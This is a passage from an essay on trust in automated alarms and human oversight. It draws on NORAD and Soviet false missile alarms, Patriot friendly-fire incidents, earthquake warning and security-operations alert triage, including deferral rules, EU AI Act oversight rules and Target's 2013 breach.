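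NORAD's staff could not tell at once whether the attack was real, so they began the procedure for a mass raid, and an officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the data they received directly from the sensors did not match NORAD's display. The satellites and radars were working normally. The satellites had detected no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine missiles, although the display showed more than 200 on their way. Brown wrote that the officers established the alarm was false in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight.

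The officers seem to have trusted the sensors more than the display. Some people were also sceptical from the beginning because US-Soviet tensions were low, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Even so, NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. Brown assured Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft.

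Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, gives a more dramatic version in his memoirs. In his account, Brzezinski is told of an attack at three in the morning and is one minute from calling the president when Odom telephones to say that other systems show nothing. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, but its timing is hard to reconcile with PBS's account, which places the alarm shortly before 9 a.m.

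The missiles on the display came from a test. The U.S. Space Force says that NORAD had scheduled a trial of new warning software on an off-line backup system, using a simulated world war as input. The simulation somehow reached the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be replicated.

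The command posts agreed with one another because they had all received the same simulation, so their agreement was not evidence of a real attack. The pattern of the apparent attack was little help either, since a good test scenario is designed to look like a real one. The posts could recognise the alarm as false because some sensor data reached them by another route.

Brown told Carter that nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating in advance and warning everyone concerned. NORAD later built a separate test site, which allowed engineers to stop testing on the live system altogether. The site cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a General Accounting Office audit for Congress. Physical separation is a stronger remedy than a rule about connections because it does not depend on anyone remembering the rule.

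### A faulty chip, June 1980

Seven months later, the fault was in the equipment that carried NORAD's conclusions to the other posts. NORAD sent them a constant stream of filler messages to check that the lines were open. Each message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. Hart and Goldwater explain that a faulty chip began randomly replacing some zeros with 2s, so "000" could become "002" or "200".

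A small version of the fault appeared on 28 May. According to a NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, SAC and the backup centre showed different numbers of missiles while NORAD and the Pentagon showed none. NORAD began to investigate.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC's officers called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Within about two minutes of the first warning, SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, because his instructions required this on any indication of an attack. The display then cleared, and SAC told the crews to shut down the engines but stay on board. Soon SAC's display showed intercontinental missiles, and later the Pentagon's showed submarine-launched missiles.

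Air Force personnel told the Senate investigators that every post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. They gave three reasons:

- The sensors had detected nothing.
- The numbers did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce.
- Different posts were receiving very different numbers.

The alert continued anyway. The talking paper shows that the Pentagon called a missile display conference 14 minutes after the first warning. It then called a threat assessment conference, which Hart and Goldwater describe as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also sets off precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off, by the senators' account after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first warning.

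Lee and See distinguish trust from action. By the time the aircraft took off, the officers no longer believed the display, but their procedures gave them no quick way to act on that disbelief.

On 6 June, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the fault came back. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines. It showed no sign of a cry-wolf effect, although the false alarm three days earlier and the deliberate attempt to repeat it might have justified one. This time the Pentagon ended its conference four minutes after the first display. The response stopped short of a threat assessment conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

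#### What NORAD and SAC changed

Before the incident, NORAD had no way of knowing what its equipment was sending to the other posts. Afterwards, it added a display of the outgoing messages and software that compared each one with the original data. It also replaced the filler messages with ordinary status messages that had no field for a number of missiles. If the equipment sent a real attack warning, an alarm would now sound at NORAD as well.

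SAC changed its rule for sending crews to their aircraft. The duty officer would normally first compare NORAD's warning with data received directly from the sensors. According to the talking paper, SAC would wait until NORAD had at least medium confidence in the warning or until direct sensor data supported it. Checking the sensor data became part of the procedure, whereas officers had previously consulted it while the procedure was under way.

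The evidence against the chip was not conclusive. According to the National Security Archive, Brown reported to Carter that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests. Ford Aerospace, a contractor that analysed the failures with NORAD's engineers, still concluded that the chip was responsible. The changes to the messages were useful because they would expose a corrupted warning whatever the cause. But GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, testimony given about four years after the false warnings, found that false events had continued.

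#### How reassuring the two cases are

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, since people recognised the error and prevented any irrevocable step. Brown had said much the same about 1979. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less reassured. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the outcome might have been worse if the Soviet Union had tested missiles at the same moment, or if relations had been tense. The odds calculation supports both points, because a coincidental test launch could have supplied a false confirmation and tension would have raised the starting probability.

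The officers were also lucky in 1980. If the faulty chip had sent the same plausible number to every post, they would have had only one of their three reasons to doubt the alarm, which was that the sensors had detected nothing, as in 1979.

Neither calculation covers the danger that Soviet officers might have detected American bombers starting their engines and treated this as evidence of an attack. When journalists asked the Pentagon whether such a chain reaction was possible, an official would say only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

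### Petrov's judgement, September 1983

The best-known false alarm occurred in the Soviet Union shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Oko early-warning satellites. The United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe, and *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes the period as one of high political tension. Three weeks before the alarm, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner (National Park Service, *Stanislav Petrov*).

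The satellite system reported one American missile launch, then four more. Petrov's orders, according to RFE/RL, were to pass the warning up the chain of command, but he reported it as a false alarm.

Petrov later gave several reasons for treating the alarm as false, which the encyclopaedia article *Stanislav Petrov* collects. He had been trained to expect an all-out American strike, so five missiles made no sense. He thought the satellite system was too new to trust fully, and the warning had passed through 30 layers of verification suspiciously fast. Ground radar showed no missiles. But he said in a 2013 interview that he had never been sure the alarm was false.

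Investigators traced the alarm to a rare alignment between the satellites' orbits and sunlight reflected from high clouds above North Dakota. Engineers later corrected the error by comparing the satellites' data with data from a satellite in a different, geostationary orbit, which stays above one point on the equator. This is also confirmation by a second source, though it is weaker than radar because both satellites depend on light from the same scene. Even so, a reflection is unlikely to dazzle both.

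#### How good his reasons were

The small number of missiles was good evidence of a false alarm. Suppose one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. Seeing five would then divide the odds that the alarm was real by 50. The argument also fits what is known about the equipment. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* concludes that the Soviet and later Russian system appeared able to detect a massive attack but could not be relied on to detect individual launches.

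The lack of radar detections is harder to assess because its significance depends on timing. Physics Today points out that radar can detect a missile only some minutes after a satellite can. The lack of detections would have meant very little in the first few minutes, but would have been close to decisive once the missiles should have come into view. Petrov's reasons come mainly from interviews he gave years later, so it is difficult to know which of them he had in mind at the time.

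He happened to be right to distrust a new system, but he had no way to check whether he was right in the time available, and his distrust would have been disastrous if the attack had been real.

#### What the case proves

Petrov's case shows that a person can disregard a convincing alarm under great pressure, but it is much weaker evidence that people in general will. He is famous because he was right. If an officer had passed the same alarm upwards and a superior had dismissed it, that officer would probably be unknown. Petrov thought his civilian training had helped him, and he contrasted himself with colleagues who were professional soldiers. If he was right about this, the outcome depended on who was on duty that night.

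It is also uncertain whether his decision alone prevented a war. The Russian mission to the United Nations has said that retaliation would have required confirmation from several sources. A government would be expected to say this about its own safeguards, but the American system also worked this way.

Petrov's best argument, that a real first strike would be massive, would have failed at NORAD in 1979. The test scenario showed a massive attack, so the same reasoning would have made the alarm more convincing. The argument also assumes that an enemy would not begin with a small strike, perhaps on a command centre. The direct sensor data correctly indicated that there was no attack in November 1979 and June 1980, whatever the false attack looked like. Officers like Petrov are valuable, but a warning centre's design should not depend on having one.

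### Earthquakes leave no time to check

An earthquake sends out fast waves that do little damage, followed by slower ones that shake buildings much harder. An earthquake early-warning system detects the fast waves near the source and sends an alert before the slower ones arrive. If the fast waves travel at 6 km a second and the slower ones at 3.5, strong shaking reaches a city 60 km from the source after about 17 seconds. A sensor 10 km from the source detects the fast waves after about two seconds. If processing and delivery take another five, the city has about ten seconds of warning.

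In the chemical plant experiments, checking one container took about eight seconds. A person who spent that long checking an earthquake alert would use up nearly all of the warning time. A town 20 km from the source gets no warning, because the shaking arrives before the alert.

Designers therefore decide in advance how strong the evidence must be. ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey runs for California, Oregon and Washington, combines signals from several ground stations and estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude. Phone apps, railways and other users then act automatically if the estimate passes a threshold. Agreement between stations helps confirm an earthquake, but the stations are all of the same kind and the same software interprets their signals, so some faults can affect them all.

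The threshold for each action can depend on how disruptive the action is. By the rule from the earlier sections, if meeting strong shaking at full speed is 1,000 times as bad as slowing a train needlessly, the railway should slow its trains whenever the chance of strong shaking is above 0.1%. San Francisco's BART railway uses ShakeAlert to slow its trains automatically, and a false alarm delays passengers by a few minutes. Halting a factory for a day would need much stronger evidence.

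SAC's rule about starting engines followed the same reasoning, and Hart and Goldwater defended it as prudent. Unlike slowing trains for an earthquake, though, running bombers' engines may cause an adversary to react, so a precaution that is easy for the operator can still be risky overall.

Automatic alerts are sometimes false. On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert warned people in Nevada and California of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City that had not happened, and the Geological Survey withdrew the report. Google's Android system detects earthquakes by using the motion sensors in people's phones to find many phones shaking at once. Google's researchers reported in *Science* in 2025 that only three of the system's first 1,279 alerts were false. Thunderstorms caused two of them. The third was a common-cause failure, in which a mass notification made thousands of phones vibrate at once.

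The Android system has also failed to send needed alerts. Google acknowledged in 2025 that the system had underestimated the first of the two large earthquakes that struck Turkey in February 2023. It sent only 469 of its most urgent alerts, although about ten million people were close enough to need one. The false-alarm record doesn't measure this kind of error, which was far more serious for the people affected than a false alarm would have been.

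### AI in missile warning

American commanders want AI to speed up warning and decision-making. In 2025, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which had taken over SAC's nuclear role, told the Senate that his command would use AI to help people decide faster while leaving authority with them. Such testimony is evidence of what commanders intend, but technical trust would require knowing the systems' error rates, preferably checked by someone outside the programme.

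An AI model that combined satellite and radar data might well detect faint or unusual launches that either source would miss. But the cases from 1979 and 1980 suggest that it could do harm if officers saw only its conclusion, because they would then have one source instead of two. A fault in the model would be a common cause of error, and the table above shows that even a small overlap makes confirmation nearly worthless. Officers would still need a display fed directly by the sensors, as SAC had in 1980, and a rule requiring them to check it.

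Training a model to recognise a nuclear missile attack is also difficult, because no recordings of one exist and engineers would have to rely mainly on simulations. A model that had learned well from them would probably have classified NORAD's test data in 1979 as a real attack. Engineers could measure the model's detection rate only on more simulations, and its false-alarm rate only on harmless events that had already happened. Pledges of human control over nuclear weapons do not resolve this, because the person in control may have no evidence except the model's output.

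## What a human in the loop can and cannot do

A person who sees only a machine's conclusion can approve it but can't check it. Approval is a check only if the person has enough time, some information that doesn't come from the machine, and the skill to judge that information. They also need the authority to refuse and few enough cases to consider each one properly. If an organisation neglects any of these, its decisions may be much the same as if it had no human in the loop.

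### Two friendly aircraft, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies them. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise the system to fire, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and took part in the Army's review of the human errors behind the shootdowns.

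The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) is the official British account of the first incident. Before dawn on 23 March, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. It seemed to be coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigators concluded the crew had followed the rules of engagement.

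Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would check again before a missile could be launched. On 2 April, a battery reported a US Navy F/A-18 as an Iraqi missile, and the command centre labelled its path a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) cites Central Command's finding that these reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

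Accounts differ on what happened next. According to Central Command's summary, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. According to Hawley, the officer in charge said, "Bring your launchers to ready", and meant only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. If Hawley is right, the second look failed because the officer didn't know or had forgotten which mode the batteries were in.

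### Time and information

A minute can be long enough to check an alarm. Students in the chemical plant experiments needed eight seconds, using an image that showed whether the alarm was real. The crew that fired on the Tornado had little information to check theirs against. Their battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider airspace. They also lacked one of the two sets of identification codes that coalition aircraft used.

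The Ministry of Defence inquiry found that the crew might have saved the aircraft by waiting, because the software would probably have reclassified it when its flight path changed. However, waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a real missile. Extra time is most useful when an operator knows what new evidence to expect.

The crew's strongest evidence was the missing reply to their query. The Tornado's transponder should have answered, but it had a fault that its own crew didn't know about, probably a failed power supply that triggered no cockpit warning. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, wrote that this identification system performed very poorly and that training exercises had already exposed the problem. The more often friendly aircraft fail to answer, the less a missing reply should worry an operator. If enemy missiles never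 answer, a missing reply multiplies the odds of a missile by 50 when 2% of friendly aircraft fail to answer, but by only about three when 30% fail.

In the F/A-18 case, the operators had plenty of information, but much of it may have come from the same source. The command centre's label followed the first battery's report, and both batteries used the same kind of radar and software. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. This looks like a common-cause failure, in which agreement between reports is only weak evidence that they are correct.

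Friendly flights also far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days, or more than 4,000 flights for each engagement. The roughly 60 batteries had potentially millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to happen.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that nine of 11 engagements by US Patriot batteries were correct, a precision of 82%. That is far higher than the precision of most SOC alerts, and it gave crews some reason to trust the system. But all nine correct engagements were of ballistic missiles. The only target classified as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado, and the software's criteria for that category were very broad because engineers had based them on weapons from all over the world. A crew with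 high functional specificity would have trusted the two classifications differently, but nobody had given the crews the information to do so.

### Skill and the ironies of automation

Automation can also erode the skills that a person needs to oversee it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic version of this argument, about industrial plants. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible, but leaves them the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, including monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

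Taking over requires more skill than ordinary operation because something has usually gone wrong, but operators who only monitor a process get little practice. Bainbridge pointed out that experienced operators could adjust a process smoothly, while inexperienced ones overshot the target and had to correct. After a long period of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Early automated plants could depend on people who had once run them by hand, but later generations of operators wouldn't have that experience.

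An operator who takes over also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled plants manually might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant's state. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. People who stop controlling a system lose both skill and awareness of its condition, so they respond worse when it fails. Human factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

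Monitoring is difficult in itself. Hawley reports that the Army general who asked for the review of the Patriot shootdowns described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Requiring operators to write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

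Bainbridge's most serious objection was that managers install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, and then ask a person to check those decisions. If the computer takes more factors into account and works faster, the person can't verify each step in real time and can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge therefore argued that a computer whose decisions people must monitor should work by methods and at a pace they can follow, even if this makes it less efficient.

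Patriot crews' training made these problems worse. The Army's inquiry criticised it for "rote drills", and Hawley adds that the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Earlier tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the training did not cover this. Breaking Defense quotes Hawley as writing that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

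*Machine Failing* (2024) emphasises how the Army bought the software more. It traces the malfunction to a disconnect between the soldiers who used Patriot and the contractors who developed it, and argues that a better organisational culture could not have prevented the malfunction. The two explanations are compatible. Better training might have made the crews more doubtful, but they would still have needed a way to act on their doubts within a minute.

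#### What more automation does

Onnasch and colleagues tested the out-of-the-loop idea in 2014 by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They divided automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system counted as more automated if it took over later stages or more of the work within a stage.

The figures in this paragraph show how consistently performance or awareness rose or fell with more automation, on a scale from −1 to 1. When the automation worked, more of it generally improved performance (0.51, from 16 experiments). When it broke down and people had to take over, those who had used more automation generally did worse (−0.34, from nine experiments). Awareness of the situation also tended to fall (−0.29), though results varied widely between experiments.

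The trade-off was sharper in six experiments that compared support for analysis with support for choosing an action, with figures of 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. This suggests that losing a SOC tool that only collects evidence is safer than losing one that also recommends what to do. But the −0.90 appears to rest on only two experiments, run by teams that shared members, because the other four did not measure how people coped after a breakdown.

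The method also used rankings, so the figures show how consistent the effects were, not how large. Most participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning question whether such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, where behaviour may emerge from the whole system. Their objection is a good reason not to apply the figures directly to a SOC. The general pattern is still plausible because it agrees with Bainbridge's account of why skills and awareness decline.

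### Authority to refuse

An operator who has a good reason to refuse also needs the power to do so. Sometimes the system's design limits that power. Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement. In other cases, an organisation gives people authority on paper but discourages them from using it. According to Hawley, Patriot's culture taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question.

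An operator may also expect more blame for overruling a machine than for agreeing with it. If a Patriot crew had held its fire and a real missile had struck, the crew would have had to explain why it ignored its display. The crew that shot down the Tornado had complied with the rules. Agreeing with the machine can therefore be safer for the operator even when it is more dangerous for everyone else. Petrov refused to confirm an alarm despite such incentives, but few organisations can count on their operators to do the same.

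The consequences of the F/A-18 incident are unclear. Central Command told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted, but Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer for not stopping the missiles after launch. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair and accused the board of hindsight bias.

An operator's authority depends on policy as well as technology. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis system and argues that organisations can use the same tools in very different ways. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over Patriot and changing its software, displays and training. The other changes matter because an operator who gains a veto but no new information has little basis for using it.

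### Workload and deferral

Even a skilled, well-informed analyst with full authority can't check every alert if there are too many. According to Ndichu and colleagues, overloaded analysts suppress whole classes of alert, skim by severity or rely too heavily on their tools' severity scores. Attackers can exploit the resulting gaps. A security operations center can reduce the load by letting software decide the clear cases and pass the rest to a person, which is called deferral.

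#### Chow's rule

While studying machines that read printed characters, the computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out when a machine should decline to answer. In the simplest version, the penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong answer and *d* for declining. The machine should decline if its best answer has less than a 1 − *d* chance of being right. If the penalty for declining is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the machine should answer only when that chance is at least 90%.

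As before, dismissing a real alert costs *M* and acting on a false one costs *F*. If an alert has probability *p* of being real, dismissing it costs *pM* on average and acting on it costs (1 − *p*)*F*. If an analyst who is always right can review it at a cost of *R*, deferring to the analyst is cheapest when *p* lies between *R*/*M* and 1 − *R*/*F*.

Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to a human review, 10 to needlessly disconnecting a computer and 200 to missing an attack. The software should dismiss alerts with less than a 0.5% chance of being real, disconnect the computer automatically when the chance is above 90% and send the rest to a person. This works only if its scores are calibrated, because a detector that gives high confidence to a wrong answer won't send the alert for review when it should.

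#### Learning to defer

Chow's rule sets a fixed cost for deferring to a person, but people make mistakes too. In Moosmann and colleagues' triage experiment, described earlier, analysts dismissed 17% of real alerts and confirmed 11% of false ones. The table adds the cost of errors at these rates to the cost of deferral. This changes the best choice for only one of the four alerts, the one with a 30% chance of being real.

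| Chance the alert is real | Dismiss | Act automatically | Defer to a perfect analyst | Defer to a fallible analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 10.0 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 2% | 4 | 9.8 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 60 | 7.0 | 1 | 12.0 |
| 95% | 190 | 0.5 | 1 | 33.4 |

When an alert has a 30% chance of being real, the software should leave the decision to the analyst if the analyst is perfect, but disconnect the computer immediately if the analyst is fallible, because the risk that the analyst will dismiss a real attack outweighs the harm of a needless disconnection. Analyst errors shrink the range of probabilities in which deferral is best from 0.5–90% to about 1.3–18%. These limits are only illustrative because the analyst error rates come from just six cases.

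The example also assumes that analysts are equally fallible on every alert. Researchers who study learning to defer train software on past human decisions as well as correct answers, so that it can estimate where a person is likely to do better. The software's uncertainty alone is then not a reason to defer. If neither the software nor the analyst can interpret an encrypted connection, a review takes time and achieves little. An analyst who knows that a company has just bought another may be far better than the software at explaining heavy traffic between them, even if the software is confident that the traffic is an attack.

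These systems need records of which human decisions were right, and a SOC often lacks them. Bainbridge's warning about skill also applies here. If the software handles all the easy cases, analysts get less of the routine practice through which they learned the job, so their error rates on hard cases may rise above those in the training data.

Learning to Defer with Human Feedback (L2DHF), a 2025 method for alert triage, adjusts which alerts it defers to analysts as they correct it. Its developers reported that it ranked alerts more accurately and deferred fewer of them on two public network traffic datasets, with 37% fewer deferrals on one. Ndichu and colleagues made an exception to their selection rules to include the preprint in their survey because they judged its methods transparent and relevant. But tests on public data can't show whether tired analysts in a working SOC would give feedback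 good enough to learn from.

#### When too many cases are deferred

A deferral rule that looks right for each alert can still send analysts more alerts than they can review. Suppose software defers 500 cases a day to nine analysts, who each take ten minutes per case. Together they can handle 432 in an eight-hour day, so the backlog grows by 68 a day. After ten days it reaches 680 cases, more than a day and a half of work. An alert about a new attack would join the end of that queue unless somebody recognised its importance before reviewing it.

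Delays become serious even before the work exceeds capacity, because cases arrive irregularly. Keeping analysts fully occupied therefore makes urgent cases wait. In a standard model of a queue with one analyst, the average time from arrival to decision is the average time the analyst spends on a case divided by the share of the analyst's time that is free. If the analyst spends ten minutes per case on average, the average case is decided 20 minutes after it arrives when the analyst is busy half the time, 100 minutes at 90% and 200 minutes at 95%.

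Under Chow's rule, managers can reduce the number of deferred cases to fit the time available by raising the penalty assigned to each review. If the penalty in the example rises from 1 to 5, the range of probabilities in which the software defers to a perfect analyst narrows from 0.5–90% to 2.5–50%. The software would then dismiss more doubtful alerts and act on more uncertain ones, so both kinds of error would increase. Managers could instead hire more analysts. If they do neither, the software's default applies to any case that nobody reaches.

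### Whether a person and an AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people made decisions, while tasks that involved creating something showed more promise.

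Adding the AI tended to help when people were better than it at the task, but when the AI was better, adding people tended to reduce performance. People seem to have difficulty telling when to overrule a system that is usually better than they are, which is the situation Bainbridge called impossible.

The finding is only a limited argument against human oversight. A SOC often doesn't know in advance whether its analysts or its software will be better at handling a new kind of attack, so it can't just choose the better one. Average accuracy may also hide the most serious errors. A reviewer who slightly lowers overall accuracy may still be worthwhile if they prevent a rare disaster, though a SOC would need evidence that its reviewers do. In most of these experiments, a person considered the AI's advice on every case, whereas deferral divides the cases between the person and the AI. The results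 are therefore stronger evidence against having a person routinely approve every decision than against a well-designed division of work.

### Judgement against speed

The best argument for human judgement is that people can use facts that the system lacks. Analysts at the university SOC did this when they closed tunnel alerts that the AI assistant had marked as uncertain. A 2026 survey of 536 practitioners by SANS, a security training organisation, also supports relying on human judgement. Two-thirds said AI guidance had misdirected them at least once in the past year, according to Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human*. Matt Bromiley, a SANS instructor, said the tools are good at structured problems and weak at new ones that depend on context. The survey relies on practitioners' memories of AI's mistakes, which they may notice more readily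 than their own.

Accountability is a second argument for keeping a human in the loop. An organisation can ask an analyst to justify a decision and hold them responsible for it. This argument is weaker if the analyst had no real chance to decide otherwise, because they then take the blame for a machine's error they could not have prevented.

The main argument on the other side is that attacks have become too fast. Bromiley described an intrusion that went from exploring the network to spreading across it within minutes. He told Help Net Security that this step is usually slow and manual, which gives defenders time to catch up. His team suspected that AI had written the attackers' scripts but had no proof. The security company CrowdStrike reported in early 2026 that criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to move from the first machine they compromised to another, down from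 48 minutes the year before. The fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike sells automated defences and can measure only the intrusions it sees, but the trend matches Bromiley's experience.

In the queue described above, an analyst who takes ten minutes per case could be busy only about 65% of the time if the average case is to finish within 29 minutes. Adding analysts would not help against an intruder who needs 27 seconds, because each case would still take ten minutes. The Illinois supercomputing centre took almost three and a half hours to cut off its 2021 intruder.

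An attacker who has moved to a second machine may not have caused serious harm yet, so a SOC that misses this move may still stop the attack. But for events that unfold in seconds, Bainbridge's 1983 conclusion still seems right. She wrote that such failures need a reliable automatic response, and that engineers shouldn't build the process if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. People can still decide beforehand which actions the machine may take and review those actions afterwards. They can also keep the decisions that allow more time, such as whether to shut down a hospital's network for a day.

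### Rules that require a person

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They should also remain aware of automation bias. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

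These rules address information, skill and authority more directly than they address time and workload. They set no minimum time for a decision and no limit on the number of cases per person. A company could therefore give a trained reviewer a working override button but assign so many cases that the reviewer never uses it. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that counts as effective oversight.

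The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by safety laws. Even then, many security tools will fall outside Article 14. AI in critical infrastructure counts as high-risk if it is a safety component, and the Act's preamble excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't cover a weapon like Patriot.

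The commitments to keep a human in the loop for nuclear weapons are only political pledges. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia was not part of the 2022 commitments or the 2024 agreement.

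The American wording is stronger than the agreement with China because it covers actions that inform the decision as well as the decision itself. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 arose in equipment that informed people, and a president who makes a decision based on a false warning is still in control under the narrower wording of the agreement with China. None of these pledges includes a way for other countries to verify it or specifies how much time or independent evidence the person must have.

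## How trust determines the use of AI in security operations

In 2013 the American retailer Target had a detector that could automatically delete an intruder's software, but its security team had switched that feature off. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) uses press reports and outside experts' analyses to reconstruct the breach that followed.

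Intruders entered Target's network on 12 November and installed software on its tills that copied customers' card details. On 30 November they installed more software on a server to send the details out of the network, and they updated it twice around midnight on 2 December. FireEye's detector raised an urgent alert each time they installed a version of this second software. Target's analysts in Bangalore forwarded the first alerts to headquarters in Minneapolis, which took no action. Data started leaving the network on 2 December, two days after the first FireEye alert. Target learned of the theft from the US Department of Justice on 12 December. The intruders took details of about 40 million payment cards and up to 70 million other customer records.

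Like Target, the vast majority of FireEye's customers turned automatic deletion off, according to two security consultants quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Target knew of data breach Nov. 30, but declined to act*. The tool sometimes mistook harmless data for malicious software, and deleting that data could halt a company's email and web traffic. MPR News' *How Target blew the data breach* (2014) quotes Edward Kiledjian, the security chief of another FireEye customer, as saying that a security team typically wants "that last decision point". He warned that keeping the decision puts pressure on the team to find and clean infected machines quickly.

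Leaving the decision to people makes sense only if someone will make it in time. Suppose one alert in 1,000 is real, a wrongly deleted file costs 10 units, an analyst's review costs 1, and an intrusion that nobody stops costs 100,000. If deletion always stops the intrusion, automatic deletion costs about 10 units per alert. Asking a reliable analyst costs 1 unit per alert, plus 100 times the share of real alerts that the team doesn't act on in time. Asking is therefore cheaper only if the team acts in time on at least 91% of real alerts.

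Target's team probably couldn't have done that. The consultants guessed that the team received hundreds of similar alerts a day, and this one had the generic name "malware.binary". A Target spokeswoman said the team had evaluated the intruders' activity and decided it did not warrant immediate follow-up.

It is less certain that automatic deletion would have prevented the theft. The intruders had been in the network for more than two weeks, had already infected most of the tills, and might have found another way to get the data out. Deletion would at least have delayed them. The Senate staff also wrote their account before Target had finished its forensic investigation.

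### Five permissions

Target could have allowed deletion on some machines and not on others. An organisation that adopts an AI tool can similarly choose which of a series of permissions to grant. The table applies these permissions to an alert about suspicious software.

| Permission | What the AI may do | What an unnoticed error does |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise | Describe the software and the machine it is on | The analyst starts from wrong facts |
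| Recommend | Give a verdict and propose deletion | The analyst may accept a wrong verdict |
| Act after approval | Delete the software once an analyst agrees | A wrong action goes ahead with a person's approval |
| Act within limits | Delete software on office laptops but not on tills | Damage can spread as far as the limits allow |
| Act alone | Choose and carry out any response | Damage can spread as far as the AI's access allows |

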